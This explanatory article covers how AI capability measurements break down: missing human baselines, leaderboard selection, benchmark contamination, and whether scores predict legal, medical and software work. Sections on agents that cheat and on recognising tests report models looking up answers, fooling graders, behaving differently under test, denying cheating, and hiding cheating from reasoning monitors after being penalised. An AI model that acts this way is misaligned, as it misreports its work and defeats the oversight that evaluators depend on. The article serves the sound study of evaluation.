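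This would provide the human baseline that the potemkin study lacked, but the published profiles are hypothetical. Several faculties, including attention and learning, still lack good tests. Sample size also limits precision. If a system beats 50 of 100 people, the 95% interval for the share of the population it beats is about 40% to 60%.

A profile of percentiles can also make a system seem more ordinary than it is. Scoring just above the median on all ten faculties would be unusual for a person, even though each score looks average. Only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten if the faculties were unrelated, or one in 11 if every pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed bell curves. Even a perfect profile would not establish invariance, since a system could match people on the chosen tasks and differ elsewhere.

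The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relies on experts instead. Its AI Capability Indicators cover nine domains, including language, creativity and robotics. For each domain, experts describe five levels and judge which one current systems have reached. They put the most advanced language models at about level 3 for language and ChatGPT-4o at level 2 for social interaction.

Officials can read these descriptions without knowing statistics, and the indicators include physical skills that text benchmarks leave out. But each level combines several properties. ChatGPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO are both at level 2 for social interaction, although only AIBO has a body and ChatGPT-4o has better social memory and problem-solving. A text-only model may be unable to reach the top of that scale however well it understands people. The levels are also too broad to show small improvements,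 and ratings from the time of ChatGPT-4o are a poor guide to current models.

### Anchoring a scale in human data

ADeLe's designers intended each level to be solvable by about a tenth as many people as the level below, but they didn't derive the levels from human results. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to check the spacing using five sets of human data, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. They define an item's level as

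*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*)

where *p* is the share of the world's population that would get it right and *B* is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. If *B* is 10, an item that 1% of people can solve is at level 2.

Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of the world's population. PISA's participants, for example, are 15-year-olds. Romero and colleagues therefore gave a language model a description of each sample, the test item and the observed success rate, and asked it to estimate the success rate for that population.

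They could check the method only on smaller steps, such as predicting a full sample's results from its younger members' results. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the typical error was 3 to 4 percentage points. Assuming that the full sample would do as well as the subgroup gave an error of about 7 points, so the language models helped.

On TIMSS, the error was 12 to 16 points. The predictions correlated with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted rates. The adjustment therefore made the predictions worse at showing which items were harder. Errors also grew with cultural distance, which is concerning because the method is meant to cover the world.

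The estimates of *B* still suggest that ADeLe's levels are not comparable across scales. *B* was about 32 for volume, 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge, so moving up two levels would make success about 1,000 times rarer for volume but about 26 times rarer for knowledge. For comprehension, *B* was close to 1, so items with higher ratings were hardly any harder for people. On the social scale, higher levels appeared easier, probably because there were too few items.

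More ordinary human baselines also have problems. Romero and colleagues cite a review by Wei and colleagues (2025), which found baselines with small convenience samples, different questions for people and models, and missing error estimates. The human levels in the four-axis version of the Epoch index need the same scrutiny. "Human level" might mean the average graduate student who answered an advertisement, so whether a model reaches it could depend on who replied.

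### Humans as a unit or as a goal

Despite these problems, Romero and colleagues want to keep people as a reference point. Most readers know roughly what a person can do, and governments need comparisons with people to judge risks and to see which tasks AI could take over. Some of the same tasks are also hard for both people and models. In earlier work that Romero and colleagues cite, both made more mistakes as addition problems and anagrams got harder.

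The argument about jobs supports testing people and AI on the same work more than it supports general tests of cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't directly predict automation, and DeepMind's researchers say cognitive tests can't replace tests of the workflow in which a system will be used.

*The next Turing tests*, an article published in *Science* in August 2026, argues against treating human likeness as the standard. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from CHIA, a Cambridge institute to which one of the article's authors belongs, describes three alternatives. "Diversity" means assessing whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role. "Partnership" means assessing whether working with AI makes people more capable or causes them to lose skills, and "systemicity" means assessing whether using it benefits society as a whole.

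José Hernández-Orallo is an author of both the *Science* article and the attempt to anchor ADeLe in human data. The two positions are compatible if people supply the unit of measurement but are not the goal. Romero and colleagues compare their scale to one based on the length of the average human foot, which can measure any object. Measuring a table in feet doesn't imply that it should be a foot long. The *Science* article's objection applies more to a scale like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, on which 100% means matching a person in every respect.

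An AI system can be a better partner for people when it is unlike them. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each diagnose 80% of cases correctly. If they make the same mistakes, working together can't get them above 80%. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right in 96% of cases, though the doctor still has to recognise when the system is right. Two AI systems with the same human percentile could therefore differ greatly in how much they help the same doctor, and a hospital would have to test the doctor and each system together to measure that help.

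## Does a measurement survive being optimised for?

Once a hospital publishes its test for AI assistants, developers can train for it, and scores may rise faster than the quality of the advice. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Two small calculations show how this can happen, first through luck and then through effort.

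Suppose a model's score is its capability plus an independent random error. Across all models, both follow bell curves with an average of zero and the same variance. If a developer tests many models and picks one that scored 4, its expected capability is

4 × *V*<sub>capability</sub> / (*V*<sub>capability</sub> + *V*<sub>error</sub>) = 4 × ½ = 2

A score that high usually takes both a good model and good luck, so a second test would on average give a score of only 2, even though nobody has cheated. A more precise test would reduce this drop. With a quarter of the error variance, for example, the expected capability would be 3.2.

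Suppose an index is the plain average of ten benchmarks. A developer trains for whichever one is easiest to improve and gains 20 points on it, which alone adds 2 points to the index. Even if the model loses 2 points on each of the other nine, the index still rises by 0.2 points.

### Publishing the best of many scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of the head-to-head votes behind Chatbot Arena's ratings. It found that the Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the Arena.

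To see how much this helps, they entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The gap is well within the margin of error of about 20 points either way for each score, but a company could still publish the higher score. If each score has a standard error of 11 points, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points too high.

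Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and a developer who compares different versions will tend to pick a better one. Comparing versions before release is normal practice. The bias comes from publishing the same score that was used to choose the version, and a new set of votes on the chosen version would remove it.

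### Practising for the test

Developers can also train a model on the kind of task a benchmark contains, without using the benchmark's own questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, using 56 base models (models not yet tuned for chat). For the same amount of training computation, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than earlier ones on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and 19 points higher on GSM8K's word problems.

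The researchers then gave every model the same extra practice, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point, mainly because the older models caught up. As a check, they copied the older models and gave the practice to only one set of copies. This created gaps of about 9 and 22 points, which disappeared once all the copies had practised.

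Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, helped to rule out memorised questions as the main cause. Testers usually score them by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text, and newer models had no clear advantage under this method. When the researchers listed the same answers as options and asked the model to pick one, newer models pulled well ahead, apparently because they had become better at multiple-choice tests.

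None of this is cheating, and practising school maths may really make a model better at it. But the 19-point gap was poor evidence that developers had found ways to get more general capability from the same computation. Giving every model the same practice makes the comparison fairer, but outsiders can rarely do this with commercial models because they can't retrain them freely.

### Faulty tests and memorised solutions

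Contamination means that the test items or their answers are in the training data. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs, using hidden tests to check the new code. It is especially exposed to contamination because its 500 problems come from public software projects. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures.

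OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. The most common fault was a test that required details the problem description didn't mention. One test, for example, accepted only solutions that contained a function with a particular name that the description never gave.

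If those 82 problems were impossible to solve honestly and the other 418 were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The leading models were already close to that limit, so further gains were probably weak evidence of better coding skill.

Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from around version 4.1 of the software. Those 31 problems are worth up to 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise over the previous six months. Memory alone could therefore produce a change of that size, though this doesn't show where the rise came from.

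OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns to see what they had memorised. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 problems each model had memorised, so nobody can simply subtract the effect from their scores.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

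### Agents that cheat

An AI agent can use tools and search its surroundings, so it can also raise its score improperly during the test. CAISI found in its own records that agents sometimes looked up the solution, as when GPT-5 found online walkthroughs of hacking puzzles. Agents also fooled the automatic grader. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but it flooded the server with data instead, and the grader accepted the resulting crash.

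In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain reports that looking up solutions had become common on SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest setting, retrieved the known fix for 63% of the problems it solved. Its score dropped sharply when Cursor blocked most internet access and the record of later changes to the code.

Cheating can make a capability impossible to estimate. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts in which it cheated.

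| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure can make the estimate too low, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task without it. When Anthropic found 11 improper solutions in Claude Opus 4.6's results on the web-search test BrowseComp, it blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model still got eight right, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

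The startup Gray Swan published current cheating rates in December 2026. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker gives agents 25 scenarios in which they could exploit a loophole instead of doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and that Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

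These rates depend on the scenarios. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used ten kinds of task, each with a planted opportunity to cheat. In one, an agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. An agent that notices the file isn't counted as cheating unless it tries to read it. Three agents appear in both sets of results.

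| Agent | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

Both tests clearly separate Opus 5.5 from the other two models, but they rank those two in opposite orders. Cheating rates also varied greatly between tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 100% of CheatBench's office-work episodes but only 2% of its board games. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues changed one sentence of a chess prompt to ask the agent to show its ability against other players.

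Even a low rate of cheating can distort a capability estimate if it happens mostly on hard tasks. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, ten of them hard, and an agent honestly solves one of the ten. If it cheats successfully on four of the other nine, its overall score rises by only 4 points, but its success rate on the hard tasks, which determine the top of a scale like METR's, rises from 10% to 50%.

### When a model recognises a test

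A model that recognises it is being tested may try harder, follow rules more carefully or hold back. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) takes its name from car software that detects an emissions test and reduces pollution only while the test lasts. It argues that evaluators can no longer assume a model behaves the same way in use as it does under test.

Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of tasks in ordinary use but on only 50% of those it recognises as tests, and it recognises half the items in a test. Its score will be 65%, and adding more items of the same kind won't correct the error. If the model instead tried harder on items it recognised, the score would be too high. An evaluator who doesn't know how recognition affects the model can't tell whether the score is too high or too low. The score measures only how the model performs under test conditions.

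A test isn't always spoiled when the model suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by artificial surroundings. If the task would make the model equally suspicious in ordinary use, the test can still be representative. Evaluators therefore need to compare test conditions with real ones, as well as count how often a model mentions being tested.

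Models' mentions of being tested are hard to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the research group Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. It may have recognised fewer tests, or just mentioned them less often. In CheatBench, agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty did not cheat less than the others.

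### Does a profile resist better than one score?

A profile makes gains confined to a single test easier to notice. In the earlier example, a profile would show a 20-point jump on one benchmark and none on related ones, while the index rose by only 2 points, which could pass for modest general progress. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI developer Poolside, reports that a model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend during training, to about 64%, while other benchmarks showed no such jump. Poolside's staff became suspicious and found that the model was exploiting a loophole.

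Singh and colleagues produced a similar pattern deliberately. They kept the amount of training fixed and raised the share of Arena conversations in the training data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the extra Arena data helped little on other tasks. The ArenaHard result alone would therefore have greatly overstated the model's overall improvement.

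An odd profile is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove gaming, because a developer who honestly specialises in coding will also produce a model that does better on coding tests than its other results predict. If the skill is real, it should carry over to new coding problems.

Formal definitions can help by limiting what counts as success. For example, if a developer trained the taxi model to pass the compression and distinction tests on every possible pair of routes, the model would have the capability as defined. But any real test covers only some pairs, so a model could learn something that works on those and fails on others.

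The main weakness of profiles is that developers can train models to score well on each dimension in turn. ADeLe's published rubrics describe what a level-4 reasoning item looks like, so a developer could have a language model write thousands of them for training. That would be fine if the trained model then reasoned better on all level-4 problems. If it improved only on problems phrased like the rubric's examples, its profile would overstate its reasoning ability. Hiding the rubrics would make this harder, but outsiders could no longer check what the scale means.

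Some training also raises several dimensions at once, so it leaves no odd pattern to notice. For example, if a profile measures science, history and law with multiple-choice questions, practice at that format can raise all three estimates and look like general progress. To detect this, an evaluator can ask the same questions in two formats, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with ARC and HellaSwag.

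Profiles also create more opportunities for selective reporting. Suppose two models are equally good on all 18 ADeLe scales and measurement errors are independent across scales. At the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 60% chance that at least one difference will look statistically significant. The developer of the model that scored higher on that scale can then advertise it alone.

On balance, a profile is better than an aggregate score for detecting narrow gains, but it doesn't stop developers from training for the test. Schmidt Sciences' 2026 research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, lists as an open question how to design evaluations that stay valid when developers train for them.

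### What the defences cost

Keeping items private prevents developers from collecting them from the web. It is expensive because experts have to write new material and often grade the answers. Outsiders also can't check private items for mistakes, which matters because OpenAI's audits found serious mistakes in public ones.

Secrecy may not last beyond the first test either. A developer that runs its own model on the Arena receives every prompt users send to it, and the same could happen with a private benchmark unless the developer agrees not to keep the questions. Scores leak information too. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated use of the same hidden test as one way information about a test reaches a model, alongside shared sources and near-duplicate items. If a developer submits ten versions of a model that would each average 70% on a private test of 100 items, and their scores vary independently,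 the best will score about 77% by chance. Evaluators can limit this by restricting the number of submissions and publishing every result, as Singh and colleagues recommend for the Arena.

New items make memorised answers useless. In fields with a formal theory, software can generate them easily, but models can learn patterns in the software's output, as they may have done with CLadder. In other fields experts have to write them, which is slow. The difficulty of new items is also unknown, so a lower score may only mean they are harder. CAISI points out that an agent with internet access can look up answers even to items that are newer than the model.

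Retiring old items limits how long they can leak, but makes results harder to compare over time. Evaluators usually keep some old items to link one version of a test to the next, and these items have had the longest to leak. Suppose new models would get half the old items right without leaks, but get 80% right because they remember some answers. Linking the versions through those items would overstate the models' abilities by about 1.4 points on the Rasch scale and make the new items look harder than they are by the same amount.

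Evaluators can check for improbable answers using results they already have, so the checks take little extra work. They work only if the evaluator knows which items are hard. OpenAI could recognise GPT-5.2's 31 successes as suspicious because engineers had studied the problems, and that audit took at least 828 individual reviews. Checks for gaming can also raise false alarms. If ten of 100 models had gamed a test, a check as accurate as the one Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried on safety tests would flag about eight of those ten, along with about nine of the 90 that had not gamed it.

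Examining how an agent solved each task gives the most direct evidence. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language model was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating on programming problems. Adding hidden tests to catch solutions that worked only on the visible ones improved detection very little. CAISI used a similar tool and had people confirm the successful cheating it reported, but warns that the tool may have missed some cases.

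Human review is slow, but AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says the institute manually reviews transcripts for all the capability results it publishes. Every model it examined for cheating on its cybersecurity tests had tried to cheat. Asking the models about it was not a reliable substitute for review, because they didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, and AISI lacked full access to that reasoning for two of the models.

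When reviewers find a shortcut, the best remedy is usually to block it and run the task again, as Anthropic did with BrowseComp. Rerunning uses more computing time, especially on tasks that take an agent many hours, and the agent may find another shortcut. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes agents that looked for a new shortcut after developers blocked the old one.

Goodhart's law can also apply to monitoring. According to Rogero, if developers penalise a model in training whenever a monitor finds cheating in its reasoning, the model can learn to keep cheating without writing about it. METR therefore credits OpenAI for avoiding training on that reasoning. This keeps the reasoning more useful to evaluators, but developers lose one way of discouraging cheating.

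## Do these measurements predict real work well enough for decisions?

Even if a model hasn't cheated or memorised any answers, its score describes only how it did on the test. Suppose a law firm buys a research assistant because the underlying model did well on a legal benchmark. The firm is assuming all of the following:

1. The model would do about as well on other questions of the same kind.
2. It would also do well on the firm's own requests, for which it has to find the relevant law itself.
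3. The finished product, with its own database and instructions, works as well as the model did in the test.
4. Lawyers who review the drafts will catch most of the remaining mistakes.
5. The mistakes they miss will cost less than the time the firm saves.

Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that a chain of inferences may not be well supported even when there is good evidence for each step. Each study has to start where the previous one ended, with the same system, kinds of cases, conditions, outcome and period.

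Suppose the model correctly answers 90% of benchmark questions that come with the relevant legal texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in the assistant's drafts. But for 20% of requests, the assistant fails to find a precedent that decides the issue, and nothing in the draft reveals this. Both results are correct, but neither study tested for missing precedents, which leave a fifth of the finished memos seriously defective. In a similar real case, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, in which tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

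The chain can also break when the studies match perfectly. If review never adds defects, then

*P*(final defect | score) = *P*(draft defect | score) × *P*(review misses it | draft defect, score)

Studies of reviewers usually report one average miss rate for all systems, but the formula uses the miss rate for systems with a particular benchmark score. In an invented example, each system writes 100 drafts, and reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defective ones, or 90%.

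| System | Defective drafts | Defects left if review catches 90% | Defects actually left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low benchmark score | 40 | 4 | 1 |
| High benchmark score | 10 | 1 | 4 |

Most of the low-scoring system's errors are invented citations, which reviewers easily spot. The high-scoring system mostly omits precedents, and reviewers often miss those omissions, so a firm that combined the two averages would choose the wrong system.

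The firm could instead test the finished memos. In Reynolds's invented results, one of 200 reviewed memos about termination clauses had a serious defect. The 95% upper limit on the defect rate is then 2.35%, below the 3% the firm is willing to accept. Of 200 memos about notice periods, 18 were defective. The firm could therefore use the assistant for termination clauses but not for notice periods, without deciding whether the model is good at "legal reasoning". The trial wouldn't show whether benchmark scores predict defects, because it covers only one system. To find out, the firm would have to try several systems on the same requests.

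### Medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published by Bean, Payne and colleagues in February 2026, is a randomised study of how well chatbots help people with medical problems. It gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or their own knowledge.

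The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenarios, and in roughly 69% of conversations when participants described the scenarios to them. But fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers included a relevant condition, and the control group did better. Participants with a chatbot chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

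Two problems limited how much people benefited from the models' knowledge. First, in 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's opening message left out important information. Second, the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones. Only 34% of the conditions they mentioned were right, and users' choices among them were right only slightly more often.

Two cheaper tests failed to predict these results. The researchers scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than real people did.

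This is strong evidence against judging a public medical chatbot by exam questions alone. However, the study tested only three models, too few to show whether models with higher exam scores generally help people more. The models date from 2024 and the participants imagined their symptoms, so the figures may not apply to frightened patients using a current model.

### Software development

SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark, accepts any code that passes its tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of software used in some of its problems to review 296 AI-written fixes, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had actually used, so METR adjusted for their strictness. After that adjustment, they would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests. Some of the rejected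 AI fixes were badly written, and others broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the models had no chance to respond to the reviewers. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Still, a 60% score on this benchmark was not a good reason to expect that a project could use 60% of a model's fixes.

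METR has also run trials to test whether AI saves developers time. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI (interval 2% to 39% longer). *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more).

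METR doesn't trust these later figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made the problem worse. If AI halved the time for half of a developer's tasks and made no difference to the others, and the developer submitted only the others, the trial would find no benefit. METR (2026) considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the time saved.

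Asking developers how much AI helps them is easier but less reliable. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about earlier gaps between perceived and measured gains.

The newest design gives everyone AI and the same task. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody has to work without AI, so the selection problem mostly disappears. However, the trial can't measure the benefit of AI over no AI, and it covers only one task.

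Faster work on one step may not speed up the whole job. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports on MIT and Wharton research on over 100,000 developers. AI agents that worked alongside them increased lines of code by 741%, proposed changes by 65% and software releases by only 20%. The researchers attributed the smaller increase in releases to human bottlenecks at the later stages. A company that counted lines of code would greatly overestimate its gains.

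### Testing whole jobs

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) avoids some of these problems by testing complete pieces of work. It measures how often AI agents' work on real paid freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent in the 2025 paper met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

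A test like this, or GDPval's comparison of professional work, doesn't require anyone to know which abilities a job needs or how they combine. An agent that lacks an ability a project needs will fail the project, even if no one thought to measure that ability. So the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is much better evidence of progress at freelance work than a similar rise in a reasoning score would be.

But the result doesn't show why an agent failed or how well it would do on another kind of project. An overall success rate of 41.3% could come from 80% on half the projects and 2.6% on the rest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the company's agents doubled their success rate from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours. In a breakdown by kind of work, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs,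 but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

A capability profile can suggest reasons for such differences, and in principle it can predict results on a job that nobody has tested yet. That would help a buyer who is considering 50 possible uses and can't run a trial of each. But the buyer needs evidence that the predictions are accurate. ADeLe's predictions became less accurate on unfamiliar benchmarks, and that test didn't include real jobs.

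### Matching profiles to jobs

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues tried to connect capability profiles to jobs. They started with 18 capabilities, such as planning and working memory, and had two language models rate 19,535 benchmark items by how much of each capability they required. The models' ratings didn't agree for two capabilities, so the researchers dropped those. They merged the other 16 into eight groups because many items required several of them at once. They then used a measurement layout to estimate six AI systems' ability in each group.

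To find out what jobs require, the researchers surveyed employees in six fields and kept 410 responses. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job, such as researching or checking. For each activity, they picked the five capabilities that mattered most and divided 100 points between them. The average points, converted to shares that add up to 1, became the weights in

ln *S* = Σ *w*<sub>*k*</sub> ln θ<sub>*k*</sub>

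where *S* is a system's suitability for an activity, θ<sub>*k*</sub> is its ability on capability *k*, and *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is that capability's weight.

Suppose an activity depends 60% on planning and 40% on language. On the logarithmic scale, a system that scores 3 on both abilities has a suitability of 3. So does one that scores 1 on planning and 6 on language, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3. If the activity needs a planning score of at least 2, the second system will probably fail despite its equal suitability. The formula doesn't include such minimum requirements, because employees said how important each capability was, not how much of it the work required. Prunty and colleagues therefore present the scores as a way to choose what to pilot, not as probabilities of success.

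All six systems were relatively strong in knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak in planning and in reasoning about objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked as the most suitable system for all 18 activities, followed each time by Gemini 3 Flash. The ranking was stable because employees wanted much the same abilities for most activities, mainly planning, knowledge, memory and language.

A plain average of the eight abilities also puts those two systems first and second, so a company choosing between systems would have learned little from the detail in the profiles. The profiles are more useful for choosing between activities. At one company, which supplied 35 responses, communicating and researching looked like the best activities to try AI on, while problem solving was important but a poorer match.

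Nobody has yet checked these recommendations against results at work. The researchers tested their method on 20 simulated systems and largely recovered the abilities they had assigned to each one. But they generated the simulated answers with the same formula they used to analyse them, so the test doesn't show that the formula describes real systems.

The tests were also mostly text and required little vision, long project work or interactive tool use, which most freelance and office jobs involve. On the eight combined scales, no item reached the top level of difficulty. The researchers tested each model on its own, while companies increasingly use agents with external memory and tools. Software that keeps track of a project's state, for example, could make up for a model's weakness at remembering where things are. A low suitability score may therefore reflect the bare model more than the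 product a company would buy.

### What governments ask for

CAISI has published open questions about measurement, not a standard of proof. Keller and colleagues ask how well tests before release predict a system's usefulness, risks and effects afterwards, and whether scores for general problem solving predict results on specific tasks. They also ask how to compare AI with people who have AI assistance and people who don't. This comparison matters because, in the medical study, the models alone did far better than the people using them.

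The methods in NIST's statistical report can quantify the uncertainty in the law firm's first assumption, that the model would do about as well on similar questions. They can't extend the result to the firm's own requests, because those come from a different population.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes firmer demands. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its chapter on safety applies to models that pose systemic risks. Signatories commit to evaluations with three properties:

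- **Internal validity:** the evidence supports the conclusion within the test setting.
- **External validity:** the results are a suitable proxy for how the model behaves outside the test.
- **Reproducibility:** others can obtain the same results with the same methods.

They also have to make a serious effort to bring out a model's full capabilities and, in most cases, involve independent evaluators. The code's list of acceptable methods includes question sets, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people. It doesn't specify how accurately a test must predict behaviour outside the test, so developers and regulators still have to argue about whether the evidence is good enough. Schmidt Sciences lists this among its open research questions, and also asks what findings would show that an evaluation was too unreliable to use for a decision.

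### What good evidence costs

Expert time is often the largest cost. In Reynolds's plan for the law firm, two lawyers separately list the precedents that each of 400 memos should cite. The assistant drafts each memo twice, once after the firm has added irrelevant cases to its search results. Lawyers then review all 800 drafts, and other people grade each draft before and after review. The lists, reviews and grades add up to 3,200 tasks, or 800 hours if each takes only 15 minutes. Reynolds calls the plan deliberately demanding and accepts lighter tests for narrower uses.

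Rare failures require even more testing. If 200 memos contain no invented citations, the 95% upper limit on their rate is still about 1.5%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 memos with none.

Buyers also need results for individual items, which developers rarely publish. Reynolds describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, a model's scores on individual questions moved by nearly 7 percentage points on average, but gains and losses cancelled out, so its overall score moved by 0.7 points. A firm that saw only the overall score wouldn't know whether the model had become worse at the questions most like the firm's own. Publishing every item would make contamination more likely, so Reynolds suggests secure access or independent auditors.

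The cost of human participants varies widely. Bean and colleagues paid theirs £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, and also needed seven doctors to write the scenarios and reference answers. METR's $50 an hour wasn't enough to keep some software developers in a trial that might require them to work without AI. As people come to depend on AI, comparisons with unaided work will probably become more expensive and less representative.

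### Can careful tests keep up?

By the time a careful study is published, it may describe models that few people still use. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified and abandoned it within about the same length of time. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR had too few hard tasks to estimate Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon precisely, so the estimate had an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

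Validation results may be going out of date faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. If a company spends a year validating a test for one model, two better models could easily have replaced that model by the time it finishes.

One reply is that a good scale can stay useful longer than the items on it. METR's estimate itself supports this, since it comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale to which evaluators can add harder items without discarding earlier results. Prunty and colleagues similarly note that job requirements change much more slowly than AI does. A company could survey its staff about those requirements once and compare each new model with them.

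Testers can also reuse much of a direct test after a new release. Reynolds argues that an update requires revisiting only the steps it affects. The law firm could keep its 400 requests, lists of precedents and marking rules, and would need only new drafts and reviews.

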